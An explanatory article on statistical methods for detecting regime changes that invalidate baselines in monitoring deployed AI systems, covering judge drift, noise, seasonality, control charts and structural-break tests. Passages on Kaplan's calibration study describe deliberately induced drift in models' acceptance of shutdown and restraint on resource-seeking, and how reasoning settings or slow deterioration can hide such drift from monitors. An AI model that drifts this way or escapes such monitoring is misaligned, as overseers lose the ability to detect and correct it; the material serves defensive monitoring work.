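# Detecting regime changes that invalidate the baselines used to monitor deployed AI systems

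## What a monitoring baseline is and how it goes out of date

Organisations that deploy an AI system usually keep measuring its behaviour, such as how often it refuses a request, how often it breaks a rule and how long its answers are. A single measurement means little unless the monitoring team knows what is normal for that system, which it usually judges from the system's recent past. A baseline is the level, spread and regular pattern of a monitored quantity, which the team estimates from an earlier period and uses as its standard of comparison.

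Baselines go out of date as providers replace models, new groups of users arrive, and teams rewrite the instructions they use to score answers. A regime change is a lasting change in the process that produces the data, after which the old baseline no longer describes normal behaviour. The break date is when that change begins. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) treats whether the system has entered a new regime as the operational question for anyone monitoring a language model.

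Suppose a company runs a customer-service assistant on a language model. Every day an AI judge, a second model that scores or labels the first model's outputs, reads 2,000 of the assistant's conversations and flags those that break the company's rules. Over a 60-day baseline period, the judge flagged 2.0% of them, or about 40 a day. Now it flags about 2.6%, or 52 a day.

Some of that difference could be noise, the variation that occurs even when nothing has changed, because each day brings a different 2,000 conversations. If every conversation had an independent 2% chance of a flag, the standard deviation of the daily count would be √(2,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 6.3 conversations (0.31 percentage points). A count of 52 is a little under two standard deviations above the expected 40, and chance alone would produce a count at least that high about once a month. A whole week at 2.6% would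 be much harder to explain by chance, since it would mean 364 flags against an expected 280, a gap of five standard deviations. Both calculations understate the noise, because conversations on the same day share causes, such as an outage or a product recall, and so vary together.

A monitor can raise a false alarm when nothing has changed, or it can miss a real change. The detection delay is the time between a real change and its alarm. In Xie's notation, the monitor computes a statistic W from all the scores so far and raises an alarm at the first time τ when W exceeds a threshold b. If the change began at time κ, the delay is τ − κ. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms, but the monitor misses more changes or detects them later. If the company sets the alarm at 52 flags in a day, it will get a false alarm about once a month and detect a real change to 2.6% within about two days on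 average. At 60 flags, false alarms come about once every year and a half, but detecting the same change takes about a week.

Testing repeatedly for change without correcting for the number of tests makes false alarms much more common. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) examined the common practice of repeating a standard significance test, at the 5% level, each time a new observation arrives. On data streams in which nothing changed, this procedure raised an alarm 75% of the time.

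Missed changes are harder to count because no alarm records them. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, collected production failures from court documents, regulatory filings and public postmortems, and classed 53% of the 36 verifiable ones as silent, meaning they came to light through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. These sources over-represent failures that hurt somebody, so the share is a poor guide to ordinary deployments. In one system Bajaj cites, accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation windows while the diversity of outputs fell by a factor of 6.5, a drop that a team with a baseline only for accuracy would have missed.

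### Where a change can originate

Users send requests, the assistant answers, and the judge scores the answers. The flag rate depends on all three steps, so a change in any of them can move it.

The system itself consists of the model's weights (the numbers set by training), the system prompt (standing instructions the operator places before each conversation), the tools the model can call, and the software that serves it. A company that rents its model from a provider controls only some of these parts. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked language models to decide on investments in startups whose founders differed only in name and university, then repeated the exercise a year later. By then, providers had retired two of the four models tested in September 2025 and withdrawn a third from the access path the audit used. The fourth was still available under the same identifier,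 but its pattern of bias was significantly different. For instance, its preference for graduates of elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size. Facchini distinguishes "version drift", in which the provider changes how it delivers the same model, from "product drift", in which the identifier comes to refer to another model or to none. In either case, an auditor can't tell from the old result alone that it is out of date. Because the study compared two dates a year apart, it shows that a change happened but not when.

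The rate can change when the inputs or users change, even if the system stays the same. Suppose 10% of the assistant's conversations concern medical products, and the judge flags 5.6% of those and 1.6% of the rest. The overall rate is 2.0%. If the medical share rises to 25% and the assistant handles each kind of conversation as before, the overall rate rises to 2.6%.

The third possible origin is the measurement, which includes the judge, the rule that selects conversations for scoring, and the logging that stores them. The judge is often a rented model too, and Li points out that a new version or an edited scoring prompt can alter its scores with no change to the product. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* describes the judge's prompt as the measurement instrument, and warns that teams routinely edit prompts as if this had no effect on function. Changes to sampling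 or logging can also alter the flag rate. If a software fault stops the system from storing conversations that end in an error, the rate may well fall while service gets worse.

These origins also interact. According to *PromptOps* (2026), a judge model can drift out of agreement with the people it stands in for because users, company policy or the kinds of cases have changed, even if the model itself has not. For example, a scoring prompt written for refund requests may do badly on medical questions.

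The company should no longer expect 2.0% in any of these cases, but its response should depend on what changed. If the system changed, the company can roll back the change, repair the fault, or accept the new behaviour and estimate a new baseline. If the users changed, the assistant may need to handle medical questions better, and the baseline may need to allow for the new mix. If the judge changed, the assistant needs no repair. The company can restore the old judge, or have the new one rescore stored conversations from the baseline period so that the same judge scores both periods. Li describes how a team that confuses these cases can roll back a healthy product, or let a real regression through because it assumes the alarm is "just the judge".

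Some teams therefore check the judge separately. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a service that gives about 300 texts a week to human raters. The service retunes its judge if the judge's agreement with the majority of raters falls more than two standard deviations below the average rater's. The judge's agreement never fell that far during a large online trial.

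### The shapes a change can take

Changes differ in their shape over time as well as in their origin, and the shape determines whether the baseline needs replacing. Statisticians who remove seasonal patterns from economic data have names for these shapes. The U.S. Census Bureau's manual for its seasonal adjustment program, X-13ARIMA-SEATS, defines each shape by a regression variable.

An additive outlier affects a single period, so its variable is 1 at time t₀ and 0 at all other times. A level shift is a lasting step, in effect 0 before t₀ and 1 from then on. A transitory change (the manual's term is "temporary change") jumps at t₀ and then fades, following α^(t − t₀) with α between 0 and 1. It resembles an additive outlier when α is close to 0 and a level shift when α is close to 1. *Intervention analysis for integer-valued autoregressive models* (2023) applies a similar method to series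 of counts, such as flags per day, with one parameter that distinguishes a single shock from a permanent shift.

The manual approximates gradual drift with a ramp, a straight-line rise or fall between two dates. The regular pattern can also change, so that one part of the cycle rises while the others fall to compensate. For the assistant, the cycle would be the week. The spread can also change while the average stays the same, which would make the company's alarm threshold wrong even though its 2.0% average is still right.

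The table shows the flag rate each shape of change would produce in the running example, without noise. The transitory change fades with α = 0.7, the drift adds 0.1 points a day, and the figures for changed spread are one possible sequence.

| Shape | First unusual day | Next day | Three days after | Seven days after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive outlier | 2.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Transitory change | 2.6% | 2.4% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
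| Level shift | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Gradual drift | 2.6% | 2.7% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| Changed weekly pattern | 2.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| Changed spread | 2.6% | 1.5% | 2.3% | 1.6% |

On the first unusual day, all six rows are the same. If the data end at t₀, the variables for an additive outlier, a transitory change and a level shift are each a row of zeros with a 1 at the end, so no test can tell them apart. The Census Bureau's program therefore computes no level-shift or transitory-change statistic for the last data point when it is also testing for additive outliers. European statisticians had the same problem in March 2020, when Eurostat's *Guidance on time series treatment in the context of the COVID-19 crisis* (2020) advised national offices to treat the first crisis figures as at least an additive outlier and to revise the label as more data arrived.

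On the second day, a level shift and a transitory change differ by only 0.18 points in the example, well within a single day's noise of about 0.3, so the extra day does little to distinguish them. Even a long record can leave some ambiguity. The manual notes that an additive outlier followed immediately by a level shift has the same arithmetic effect as two level shifts in a row, and *Comments on "Challenges of cellwise outliers"* (2026) notes more generally that more than one outlier process can always account for the same contaminated series.

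A detection method that mistakes a single outlier for a change in variance can place the change at the wrong time. *A comparison of two methods for detecting abrupt changes in the variance* (2016) describes simulations in which the variance changed sixfold at the 34th observation and a single outlier occurred at the 45th. One of the two methods reported exactly one change in 94% of the series, but nearly always at the outlier. The other method was practically unaffected in a similar test with the outlier further away, so the weakness depends on the method.

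### A standard taken from the past

All of this assumes that the company knows what "unusual" means, but it learned that from the data whose relevance is in doubt. According to the Census Bureau's manual, an observation counts as an outlier because the fitted model describes it less well than it does most others, so a badly inadequate model can produce inappropriate corrections. A baseline has the same problem. If the 60 days included a week-long fault, both the average and the spread are too high, and the next fault of that kind may pass as normal.

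An outdated baseline can hide real problems as well as cause false alarms. Suppose the medical customers stay and 2.6% becomes the normal flag rate. Some months later, the judge starts missing almost a quarter of the violations it used to catch, and the flag rate falls to 2.0%. Because that exactly matches the old baseline, the dashboard appears to show an improvement.

Letting the baseline move with the data doesn't solve the company's problem either. Thirty days after a lasting rise to 2.6%, a rolling 60-day average is 2.3%. After sixty days it is 2.6%, and the rise no longer stands out from the baseline, whether or not anyone has found the cause. In simulations of interacting AI agents, *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) found that fixed limits kept raising alarms at ordinary learning, while moving limits failed to flag a slow, deliberate deterioration.

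Breaking the circle requires evidence from outside the monitored series, such as a record of when the provider changed the model, a set of conversations with human labels, or a breakdown of who the users are. Xie adds that once a monitor signals a break, the guarantees that rested on the old regime, including the false-alarm rate, may need to be suspended and rebuilt. The company chose its threshold of 60 flags when 40 was normal. With 52 as the norm, the same threshold triggers an alarm about once a week.

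### What NIST found about current practice

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest account of how practitioners cope with this. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, after its Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. The report concludes that best practices, validated methods and even common terminology for monitoring are "nascent".

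The report describes baselines as a gap, its word for an area that is under-explored or gets too little attention. One participant asked, "Were performance baselines established?" Others wanted agreed "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. The report lists detecting drift and degraded performance as a barrier, meaning a known obstacle, along with the cost of tracking a system over long periods and the shortage of reliable labels. After deployment, labels often come late, cost a lot or never arrive. Without them, a team can see that its flag rate has moved and still not know whether the assistant's answers got worse.

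Participants also complained that they lacked trusted guidelines for choosing methods and tools, and that it was unclear what to do after finding an anomaly. One called the uncertainty in monitoring results "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored". The report leaves open how often to monitor and what should trigger a fresh evaluation.

This is stronger evidence of what practitioners find difficult than of how common each difficulty is. The organisers invited the participants to the two smaller workshops, worked from notes rather than recordings, and sorted statements by theme, so nobody can work out from the report what fraction of companies monitor without a baseline. The literature review also stopped in June 2025, before most of the work on drifting judges and expiring audits described above. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that useful methods may already exist outside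 AI under other names, and that people who monitor AI may be overlooking them. Such methods certainly exist for detecting regime changes. Xie traces the kind of alarm rule set out above to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page on continuous inspection schemes.

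## Measuring how much an unchanged system varies

To judge whether 2.6% is unusual, the company needs to know how much the flag rate varies when nothing has changed. If conversations were independent, the standard deviation of the daily rate would be the binomial figure calculated earlier, 0.31 percentage points. Suppose the 60 daily rates in the baseline instead have a standard deviation of 0.63 points, or about 12.6 flags. A day at 2.6% is then less than one standard deviation above average. The threshold of 60 flags would give a false alarm about every 16 days, rather than every year and a half as the binomial figure implied.

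### Noise in the answers, the questions and the scores

A language model picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random according to a set of probabilities, so it may handle a request well once and badly the next time. Setting a parameter called temperature to zero makes the model always pick the most probable token, but answers still vary because the serving software can round its arithmetic differently depending on which other requests it is processing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites work that found standard deviations in accuracy of up to nine percentage points at temperature zero. A monitor that reads the token probabilities directly avoids much of the randomness of sampled answers.

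The choice of questions adds noise too, since some are harder than others. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this "data noise" from the "prediction noise" of repeated answers to one question. By the law of total variance, they add up:

total variance = variance of the average score across questions + average variance of repeated answers to the same question.

Averaging several answers per question reduces prediction noise. Comparing two models question by question, called pairing, reduces data noise, because a question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant, but by only 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging. The company can't pair its live conversations, because users don't send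 the same requests each day.

The judge also makes mistakes. If it catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable conversations, a flag rate of 2.0% corresponds to a true violation rate of about 1.3%, and about half the flags are wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that a judge's scores, once corrected for such errors, can give a more precise estimate than a limited number of human labels. This advantage is largest when the true rate is near one half, so it should be smaller for a company with a 2% rate.

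Different judges also disagree. Messing had three AI judges score 141 answers to safety questions and calculated how much each source contributed to the variance of the average score. Differences between the judges contributed 43.8%, and their disagreements over particular answers another 16.7%. Rewording the scoring prompt had almost no effect on average, but it affected the judges differently, which contributed 12.4%. In Messing's safety and political-ideology examples, standard errors calculated the usual way were 53 to 70% smaller than those that included these sources.

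Collecting more data with a single judge doesn't correct for that judge's bias. Messing tested this on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. With 2,000 matches, 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained the average across all judges and prompts only 78% of the time, because the intervals had narrowed around one judge's results. Adding judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *JudgeSense* (2026) cites an estimate that nine leading judges provide about as much independent information as two.

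These figures matter most to someone who wants the true violation rate. But the company wants to know whether the rate has changed, and if the judge is consistently too strict, most of its bias cancels in a comparison of the two periods. The bias doesn't cancel if the judge changes, or if users submit more of the cases on which it is unusually strict.

### Conversations and days that vary together

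None of this random variation explains why the observed spread is twice the binomial spread. When a conversation's score is either 0 or 1, its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a flag, and this already includes prediction noise, data noise and the judge's random mistakes. Something must shift many of the same day's scores in the same direction to raise the daily standard deviation to 0.63.

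Survey statisticians measure this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an average. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the formula, which comes from the statistician Leslie Kish:

DEFF = 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1),

where n̄ is the average number of observations in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between two observations in the same cluster. If the 2,000 conversations come from 500 users with four each, and ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1.9 and the daily standard deviation rises from 0.31 to 0.43 points. Clusters can also form around a prompt, as when hundreds of people ask about the same recall. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, reports that standard errors can more than triple once they allow for repeated answers to the same question.

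A whole day's conversations can form a cluster. If there are 2,000 of them, a correlation of only 0.0015 between them produces a design effect of 4, enough to explain the company's doubled standard deviation. Scoring 20,000 conversations a day instead would then reduce the standard deviation only from 0.63 to 0.56 points, because all the conversations in a day would share the same disturbance.

Neighbouring days can resemble one another too, for instance when a recall brings complaints for a week. This is autocorrelation, the tendency of values close in time to resemble one another, so that each new value carries less fresh information. The lag-one autocorrelation r is the correlation between each day's value and the previous day's. If the correlation between days k apart is r to the power k, the standard error of an n-day average is approximately

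SE = (s/√n) × √((1 + r)/(1 − r)),

where s is the daily standard deviation. For the company, s is 0.63 and n is 60. With independent days the standard error is 0.08 points. With r = 0.5 the second factor is √3, and the standard error rises to 0.14. The 60 days then say as much about the average as 20 independent days would. The estimate of r is rough as well. An estimate of 0.5 from 60 days is compatible with true values from about 0.3 to 0.7, which would put the standard error anywhere from 0.11 to 0.19.

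Under the binomial calculation, a week at 2.6% was five standard deviations above the baseline. Accounting for the observed spread, this autocorrelation and the error in the baseline reduces the gap to 1.5 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one week in eight.

### Weekly and yearly cycles

Some variation follows the calendar, and a team can subtract the part it can predict. Anthropic (2026) found in its June *Economic Index* report that personal use rose from about 35% of conversations with its Claude models on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Suppose the company's flag rate is 1.8% on weekdays and 2.5% at weekends. That difference would account for a quarter of the daily variance, and comparing each day with the average for that day of the week would cut the standard deviation from 0.63 to 0.54 percentage points. A baseline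 of 56 or 63 days works better for this comparison than one of 60 because it contains each day of the week equally often.

A system's performance can vary with the time of day and the day of the week even when the requests stay the same. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave one fixed version of OpenAI's GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. The 6,930 answers showed no long-term trend, but daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20% of the variance in the series, with a difference of 0.14 between high and low on a scale from 0 to 1. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that providers may use cheaper computing methods when their servers are busy, though they could not observe this from outside. The study shows that such rhythms can occur, but because it covered only one task and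 one model, it is weak evidence of how common they are.

Models also differ in how steady they are. *GardenBench* (2026) ran the same tasks every day from 17 to 31 August 2026. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 Mini stayed close to their averages, DeepSeek V4 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro varied most, and no model had a consistent trend. A company that changes models therefore needs a new estimate of the spread even if the average stays the same.

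Yearly cycles can be larger. In its back-to-school report, OpenAI (2026) counted more than 460 million US messages a week about classwork and homework at the school-year peak, and more than 180 million in summer. According to Anthropic's June report, tax questions to Claude were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

A 60-day baseline is too short to contain a yearly cycle. If the company builds its baseline in October and November, a wave of product returns in January may look like a regime change. Even a full year of data includes each season only once, so it can't distinguish a January rise that will recur from lasting growth that began in January. Statisticians remove the effect of the time of year from a series by dividing by or subtracting a seasonal factor, but estimating that factor takes several years of data. By then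 the provider may have retired the model. The seasonal pattern can also change abruptly, as it did in many economic series in 2020.

Comparing groups with different calendars can help when the history is too short to show seasonal variation. Anthropic's March 2026 report, *Learning curves*, found that coursework fell from 19% of conversations on Claude.ai in November 2025 to 12% in February 2026. The share fell 12 points in countries where most students were on a break and 5 points where term was under way. School holidays therefore explain part of the drop, but something else was also reducing coursework's share. Anthropic notes that growth in sign-ups was bringing in more casual users at the time.

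### Errors in the baseline itself

Factory engineers have dealt with a similar problem for decades using control charts, which plot a measurement over time and raise an alarm when it crosses a limit. A chart's average run length is the average time before its first alarm when nothing has changed. The usual figures for it assume that the engineers know the measurement's true average and spread, but in practice they estimate both from a baseline sample, called the Phase I sample.

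Suppose the company sets its limit three standard deviations above the mean, and the daily rates follow a normal distribution. If it knew the true mean and standard deviation, one day in 741 would cross the limit by chance. If its estimate of the mean is one standard error (0.14 points) too low, one day in 366 would cross, and if the estimate is one standard error too high, one day in 1,571 would. Errors in the standard deviation matter more. Sixty days with this autocorrelation leave the standard deviation uncertain by about 12%, and if the estimate is 12% too small, about one day in 250 would cross the limit.

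Any error in a baseline persists for as long as the team uses that baseline. *Sensor Monitoring Towards Industry 4.0* (2026) proves for one type of chart that, once the baseline data are fixed, the time to a false alarm follows a geometric distribution. This means the chart has the same chance of a false alarm at every step, and that chance depends on which baseline sample the team drew.

The average run length, or time until a false alarm, can be long across many possible baselines even when errors in those baselines make early false alarms more likely. If half of all companies estimate the mean one standard error too low and half one standard error too high, their average run length is 968 days, longer than the intended 741, but the chance of a false alarm in the first 30 days rises from 4.0% to 4.9%, assuming days are independent. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across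 the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) describes the same effect in the quality-control literature and proposes stating a minimum acceptable run length, along with the share of possible baselines allowed to fall short of it.

The baseline length needed depends on the chart and on what the team wants to guarantee. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) tested a chart for short production runs, designed for an average run length of 30. With 25 baseline samples, the actual average ranged from about 24 to 31, and the paper recommends at least 100 samples if the run length has to be guaranteed. *Controlling the EWMA S² control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) studied a chart that monitors variance, allowing a 25% chance of a false alarm in the first 1,000 steps. It found that limits based on 50 or more samples hardly differed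 from those for a known variance.

The company's 60 days are worth about 20 independent days for estimating the mean, so they fall short of both numbers. At r = 0.5, it would need about 150 days to match 50 independent ones and 300 to match 100. A baseline that long would probably include several changes of model, prompt or users, so it would not describe a single regime. The alternative in the 2021 paper is to keep a short baseline and widen the limits to allow for its error. This restores control of false alarms but makes the chart slower to detect real changes.

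### Calibrating a test with changes of known size

A team can learn how often it will raise a false alarm by measuring ordinary variation. To learn which real changes it would miss, it also needs to know how the test responds when a model does change. Kaplan (2026) measured both in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, by testing unchanged models against themselves and then deliberately making them worse.

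Kaplan tested two models with freely available weights: Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which does not. Thirty questions tested whether a model would decline options that expanded its resources or influence beyond what its task required, and another 30 tested whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each question had six paraphrases. Another 35 prompts were plainly harmful requests that a model should refuse. A separate model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, classified each answer as aligned or not.

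The first step was a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged system to show how much difference noise alone produces. Every version of a model answered every question twice. On the self-interest questions, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% intervals wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons, which matches the expected 5%. The company can do something similar by comparing weeks within its baseline. If much more than 5% of these comparisons show a significant difference, its standard errors are too small.

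Kaplan then fine-tuned the models, or trained them further, on 6,000 medical questions and answers. The share of subtly harmful answers, which Kaplan calls the dose, ranged from none to all. Because fine-tuning can change behaviour whatever its content, Kaplan used a model fine-tuned only on correct advice as the comparison. For example, with reasoning switched off, Qwen's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 31 percentage points after training on correct advice alone.

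Kaplan paired all comparisons by question and treated the six paraphrases as one unit when calculating the intervals. Treating them as independent would have understated the variance by a factor of up to three. Kaplan also scored the same replies twice to separate the sources of noise. Across six self-interest comparisons, the classifier judging the replies accounted for 2 to 16% of the variability and the models' randomness for 73 to 96%. A better judge would therefore have improved precision very little, while more questions would have helped. Messing found that judges mattered far more, but compared different judges, whereas Kaplan used the same one throughout.

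Kaplan defines the smallest detectable shift as one that a two-sided test at the 5% level would find 80% of the time. It equals 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80% chance of detection). On the self-interest questions, this was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, 6.5 to 8 with reasoning off, and 8 to 11 for Llama. Halving the smallest detectable shift requires four times as many questions.

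The table gives the change in the share of aligned answers on the self-interest questions, in percentage points, compared with the model trained on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
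| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen showed no detectable change until 90% of its training answers were harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights had already shifted by 30 points when 75% were harmful. In a separate run at 75%, allowing at most 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the shift from 21 points to 5. Reasoning moved every version towards the top of the scale, which left less room for differences to show, but this explains only part of the 30-point gap. A team that tests only the default setting could miss a change that appears once someone turns reasoning off to save money.

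Where the test found no significant change, Kaplan reported how large a change could still be present, using the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. For Qwen at a dose of 75% with reasoning on, that range was ±2.9 points. At 25% with reasoning off it was ±9.2, so the lack of a significant result there is weak evidence that nothing changed. Even the ±2.9 range is somewhat optimistic, because Kaplan ran the two versions on different server instances, and readings of the same unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between instances.

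The study covers two small models, drift that Kaplan deliberately induced, and mostly one training run per dose. It did not test provider updates or models that deliberately hide a change, and both AI judges rated the questions as recognisably test-like. It is unknown whether reasoning hides drift as thoroughly in larger models. The method carries over more easily than the figures, since any team can calculate its own smallest detectable shift.

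The company can use the 2.8 rule to calculate how many days of data at 2.6% it needs for a single comparison with the baseline to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

| Assumption about the noise | Daily standard deviation | Standard error of the 60-day mean | Days needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent conversations | 0.31 points | 0.04 points | 3 |
| Observed spread, independent days | 0.63 points | 0.08 points | 11 |
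| Observed spread, autocorrelation of 0.5 | 0.63 points | 0.14 points | 44 |

If the next 30 days instead average 2.1%, the 90% interval for the change runs from −0.3 to +0.5 points under the assumptions in the last row. The company could rule out a lasting rise to 2.6%, but not a rise of half a point.

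## Testing past data for a break

Suppose the 30 days after the baseline average 2.6% instead. The company then has 90 daily flag rates, 60 averaging 2.0% and 30 averaging 2.6%, and wants to know whether noise alone could have produced the gap. Economists call a lasting change like this a structural break. The right test depends on whether the company knows, before looking at the data, when the change would have happened.

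### A break at a known date

Suppose the company released a new version of the assistant at the end of day 60 and logged the date. The economist Gregory Chow published a test for this situation in 1960. It fits the data twice, first with one average for all 90 days and then with separate averages before and after the release. Two averages always fit at least as well as one, even if nothing has changed, so the test compares the improvement with the noise that remains. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, a lecture for economists, sets out the statistic, which is

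F = [(SSE₀ − SSE₁)/k] ÷ [SSE₁/(n − m)].

SSE₀ is the sum of squared differences between the daily rates and the single average, and SSE₁ is the same sum with two averages. There are n = 90 days, m = 2 fitted averages, and k = 1 parameter that the test allows to change.

With a daily standard deviation of 0.63 points, SSE₁ is 88 × 0.63², or 34.9. The single average, 2.2%, is 0.2 points from the earlier level and 0.4 from the later one, so using it adds 60 × 0.2² + 30 × 0.4² = 7.2 to the sum of squared differences. F is therefore 7.2 ÷ 0.63², or about 18. If nothing had changed, F would exceed 3.95 only 5% of the time.

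This calculation assumes that the days are independent, that the spread is the same before and after the release, and that the noise follows a normal distribution. Normality matters little with 30 days or more on each side. Unequal spread matters more, and Hansen recommends a Wald test, which estimates the noise separately for each period:

W = (difference between the averages)² ÷ (s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂).

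If the standard deviation had risen to 0.9 points after the release, F would be 13.5 but W only 10.7. F would overstate the evidence because it uses a noise estimate pooled across both periods, which is too low for the shorter, noisier one.

The company's daily values are correlated. An autocorrelation of 0.5 triples the variance of a long average, so F falls from 18 to about 6. That is still above the threshold of about 4, and chance alone would produce a value this large about 1.4% of the time. But the true autocorrelation could be as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7. At 0.3, F would be 9.8. At 0.7, it would be 3.2, which isn't significant even if the break date were known in advance.

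The test also assumes that the company chose the date without looking at the flag rates. If it notices a rise on a chart and then finds a matching release, it has searched for the best date. Testing only the releases in its log is a smaller search, and the company can correct for it by dividing the 5% error rate by the number of releases. An F of 6 is still significant with three releases, where the threshold is 5.7, but not with four, where it is 6.2.

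### A break at an unknown date

A provider may change a rented model without telling its customers, so the company may have no date to test. In 1960 Richard Quandt suggested calculating the statistic at every possible date and taking the largest value. But any noisy series has some date at which the averages before and after differ most, even if nothing changed. In a long series with no break, the largest F over the middle 70% of dates exceeds 3.84, the large-sample threshold for a single date, about 40% of the time.

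In 1993, Donald Andrews worked out the distribution of the largest value, and the procedure is now usually called the Quandt–Andrews test. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003) gives corrected thresholds from 100,000 simulations. *Another numerical method of finding critical values for the Andrews stability test* (Anatolyev and Kosenok, 2009) calculates the thresholds without simulation. The table gives both sets of thresholds for one changing parameter at the 5% level.

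| Share of days excluded at each end | Simulated threshold | Calculated threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7.87 | 8.04 |
| 15% | 8.68 | 8.86 |
| 5% | 9.71 | 9.90 |

The simulated values are slightly low, partly because the simulation checks a continuous process only at separate points and misses some of the peaks between them. For a single known date, Andrews's table gives 3.79, but the exact value is 3.84.

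Both sets exclude dates near the ends of the sample, which statisticians call trimming. Near an end, one of the two averages covers only a few days, so a single bad day can produce a large F. Including more of these dates also raises the threshold for every other date, and the threshold would rise without limit if the test allowed breaks arbitrarily close to the ends. Hansen recommends excluding 15% at each end. In a 90-day sample, that leaves days 14 to 76 as possible last days of the old regime.

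The company's uncorrected F of 18 is well above the threshold of nearly 9. The corrected value of 6 is below it, and also below the 10% threshold of 7.3. Without any real change, the largest value would be at least 6 about 17% of the time. The same 90 days are therefore fairly strong evidence of a change at a release the company had logged, but weak evidence of a change at some unknown date.

The threshold also rises with the number of parameters that may change. If the company fits a separate average for each day of the week and lets all seven change, Andrews's simulated threshold for the Wald statistic rises from 8.68 to 22.06. If it expects all seven days to rise or fall together, it can hold the weekly pattern fixed and test only the level.

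These thresholds are large-sample approximations, and they can overstate the evidence for a break when the sample is small. Hansen tested a seven-coefficient model of US economic growth on quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The largest Wald statistic was 27, which has a p-value of 0.008 in the standard tables. When Hansen simulated data without a break from the fitted model, the p-value was 0.106. The company's one-parameter test should be less affected, but autocorrelation makes the problem worse. A sensible check is to simulate many 90-day series with the estimated autocorrelation and no break, run the whole procedure on each, and count how often it detects a break.

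### Several breaks

A test for one break can miss a change that later reverses. Suppose the rate is 2.0% for 30 days, 2.6% for the next 30, and 2.0% for the last 30. Fitting two breaks would reduce the sum of squared errors by 7.2, as in the main example, but fitting the best single break reduces it by only 1.8. Even if the days are independent, F is then only about 4, well below the threshold for a break at an unknown date.

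Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method to several breaks in 1998. For a given number of breaks, it chooses the dates that minimise the sum of squared errors, subject to a minimum length for each segment. Trying every combination quickly becomes impractical, since there are 41.5 million ways to place five breaks in 90 days. But those 90 days contain only 4,095 possible segments. Dynamic programming calculates the error of each segment once and then builds the best combination from them. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) reviews the theory.

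Casini and Perron recommend a double-maximum test to decide whether there is any break. It finds the best dates for one break, two breaks and so on up to a limit, usually five, and takes the largest of the resulting statistics, with a threshold that allows for this wider search. It is almost as powerful as a test given the right number of breaks in advance. A sequential test can then count the breaks by repeatedly checking whether adding one more would significantly improve the fit. If the sequence starts from zero breaks, a reversal like the one above may stop it at the first step.

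### How precisely the data date a break

The usual estimate of the break date is the date with the smallest sum of squared errors. Bai derived an approximate interval around it, which for a change in an average is

estimated date ± c × (s²/δ²) × (1 + r)/(1 − r),

where δ is the size of the shift, s the daily standard deviation and r the autocorrelation. Hansen gives c as 7.7 for a 90% interval and 11.0 for a 95% interval.

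For the company, s²/δ² is 0.397 ÷ 0.36, or 1.1. The 95% interval for the date of the break is about ±12 days if the days are independent and ±36 days if their autocorrelation is 0.5. With an estimated date of day 60, the second interval runs from day 24 to beyond the end of the data. The company could not use it to decide which of two releases two weeks apart caused the rise.

The formula does not include the length of the sample, because days far from the break make the two averages more precise but add little information about which day separates them. A larger shift narrows the interval much more than a longer sample would. If the rate had risen by 1.2 points instead of 0.6, the interval would be a quarter as wide.

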